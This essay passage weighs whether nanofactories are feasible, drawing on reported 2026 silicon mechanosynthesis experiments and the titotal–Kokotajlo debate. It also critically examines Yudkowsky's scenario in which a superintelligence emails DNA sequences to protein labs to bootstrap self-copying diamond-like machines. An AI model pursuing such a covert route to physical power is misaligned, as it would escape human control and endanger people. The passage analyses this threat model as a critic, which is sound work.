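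In May 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported work much closer to what Drexler had in mind, with Freitas and Merkle as co-authors. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally makes images by measuring a tiny current between a sharp tip and a surface. They reversed the usual arrangement, using tall molecules standing on a silicon wafer as the sharp tips and a flat silicon chip above them as the building site. Each molecule could both image the chip and deliver a pair of carbon atoms to it. This also deals with Moriarty's question about how to find a tool, because every upright molecule produces its own image of the chip.

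The group worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to expose a pair of reactive sites. Then they stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool, lined it up, switched off the voltage and moved the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres. When they pulled back, the carbon pair stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 cases, or 93 per cent. The group placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and added more pairs to some of those already in place to make chains of four carbon atoms.

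The success rate may be overstated. If a tool bonded to the chip and then took its carbon back, it would look as if nothing had happened, and the group would have tried again a little closer. Such failures would not be counted among the 197.

No one could have predicted from the calculated bond strengths that this would work. As the tool pulls away, either the carbon pair's bond to the tool's germanium atom or its bond to the chip's silicon can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond. By these figures, the silicon bond should break and the tool should keep its carbon, but usually the germanium bond broke and the carbon stayed on the chip. The difference between the two strengths is only 0.061 electronvolts, and errors of that size are common in such calculations. A simulation of the whole movement did give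 the right outcome, but the group published it alongside the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand.

A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 cases, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Covering the surface with hydrogen and exposing only the intended sites therefore helped a great deal, as Drexler's reply to the worry about surfaces suggests. But Jones was also partly right, because when Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms spontaneously rearranged into a new pair across the gap, even at this temperature.

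Smalley's sticky fingers problem also appeared. Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which they calculated would hold the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool never released its pair and instead removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero. Stickiness is therefore a problem, but a designer can control it, in this case largely by changing one atom. The calculation also correctly predicted the direction of the change, because the difference in bond strength was larger this time, about 0.3 electronvolts.

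These are still very small structures. Making two four-carbon chains side by side takes four steps, with measured success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so all four should succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. Drexler's gear would need about 1,750 steps if each added two atoms, and to have an even chance of success, the error rate per step would have to be below about one in 2,500.

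*Mechanosynthesis*, an article on the results, notes that the builder could get round this by detecting and correcting errors. Drexler proposed the same thing in 1981. If 7 per cent of steps go wrong but the machine repairs all but one in a thousand of the errors, the remaining error rate is 0.007 per cent. Blue and colleagues took a first step by removing a silicon atom that had ended up in the wrong place. But checking each step requires measuring it, so a factory that works this way keeps collecting new data while it runs.

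### Yudkowsky's route through proteins

Yudkowsky's proposed route begins much as Drexler's did in 1981. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong copy of the post, a superintelligence works out how to predict protein structures and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Somebody mixes the proteins, which form something like an artificial ribosome controlled by sound waves. This builds a second stage of machinery, which builds a third that makes diamond-like machines. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called the final product "diamondoid bacteria" that would run on sunlight and copy themselves using material from the air.

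Yudkowsky and Soares defend the general idea in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to their book. Algae already copy themselves using sunlight, some in less than a day. Proteins also help make non-protein materials such as bone and wood. Evolution can only reach designs through small steps that are each useful, so it has left many possible machines untried. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even if a machine is possible in principle, early superhuman AIs may be unable to build it. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could, because the task seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and testing need not take long.

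Algae are strong evidence that self-copying machines of some kind are possible, but much weaker evidence that diamond-like ones are, and they are little help in planning how to build them.

The first stage has become far more plausible since Yudkowsky described it. AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for natural proteins, and programs now design new proteins as well. In 2023 Baker's group reported that about 19 per cent of the proteins one program designed to attach to chosen targets did so in the laboratory. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that deep learning has opened a path to molecular machinery through protein engineering.

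Suppose a first-stage machine needs ten new proteins, and each design has that chance of working. If the designer orders one version of each, all ten will work about once in 16 million attempts. Ordering 20 versions of each gives about an 86 per cent chance that every part has at least one working version. But the vial then holds 200 proteins, most of them useless and some perhaps harmful to the rest, and without a measurement nobody knows which to remove. A superintelligence would surely design better proteins than today's programs do, but attaching to a target is much easier than forming a machine that moves and follows instructions.

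Yudkowsky's passage describes a way to send instructions into the vial, but no way to get measurements out of it. In Drexler's 1981 paper, by contrast, the machines would check that each change had happened, and molecular sensors would report to the operators. A superintelligence could add something similar, such as proteins that glow when a step succeeds. It would then be running experiments, though perhaps very quickly and in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

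The least developed part of the route is the change from wet machines to dry ones. The tools that CBN used carry radicals that would react with water almost at once, which is why the group worked in a vacuum. Protein machines normally need water. Some intermediate machine would have to build stiff parts in water and then keep working after the water was gone, and neither Yudkowsky in his passage nor Drexler in his 1981 paper says what it would consist of. titotal raises a similar objection, asking why a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a precise, computer-controlled machine, and how it would stop two tools from sticking together. Drexler could answer that an enzyme surrounds its target and needs no long, stiff arm. That answer works for reactions an enzyme can carry out, but building diamond may require others.

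titotal's broader verdict in 2023 was that diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead" and that, at the current rate, a nanofactory was at least 60 years away. Supporters had certainly been too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler might take one or two decades. But titotal's first verdict also aged badly. It rested on published work, and one commenter on LessWrong had already heard of at least two private companies pursuing the idea. Even so, CBN's results are on silicon, not diamond, and they come nowhere near a factory.

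Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to titotal that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not how fast human research moves. He gave them about a 50 per cent chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would consist of diamond-like material. titotal thought experiments would be the bottleneck, since people would have to run them or build an automated laboratory first. Kokotajlo was unsure whether data or computing power would be the main constraint, and thought an automated laboratory might take a year or two. He admitted that his 50 per cent was a guess, and titotal's figures were guesses too. Both were discussing a superintelligence that could run experiments, which is an easier case than one that has only the public record.

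Yudkowsky accepted part of the criticism and wrote that he had mostly started to say "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", because people objected that nobody knew how to build a diamond lattice by mechanosynthesis. The broader claim is more plausible, since a superintelligence could choose from many more materials, but the existing calculations support it less because the most detailed ones are about diamond.

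### What would settle each step

Some steps need only known physics, while others probably need new measurements:

| Step | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Holding a stiff tool steady at room temperature | Known law, with a short calculation |
| Showing that a small covalent part is stable | Known law, with heavy computation |
| Designing proteins that fold as planned | Mostly existing data |
| Predicting which bond breaks as a tool pulls away | Known law if the difference is large, otherwise a new measurement |
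| Keeping friction, wear and contamination low in a whole machine | Probably new measurements |
| Getting many new proteins to form a programmable builder | Probably new measurements |
| Moving from machines in water to machines in a vacuum | New measurements, unless someone finds a very predictable design |

Several of these steps probably need measurement, but a better approximation to quantum mechanics could let calculation replace it. Chemists usually aim for errors below about 0.04 electronvolts, which would have been just accurate enough to compare the bonds in CBN's tool. A superintelligence might do better, and it could check its method against the published results for hundreds of attempts. But it would have less data than CBN, which keeps the data underlying those results as intellectual property.
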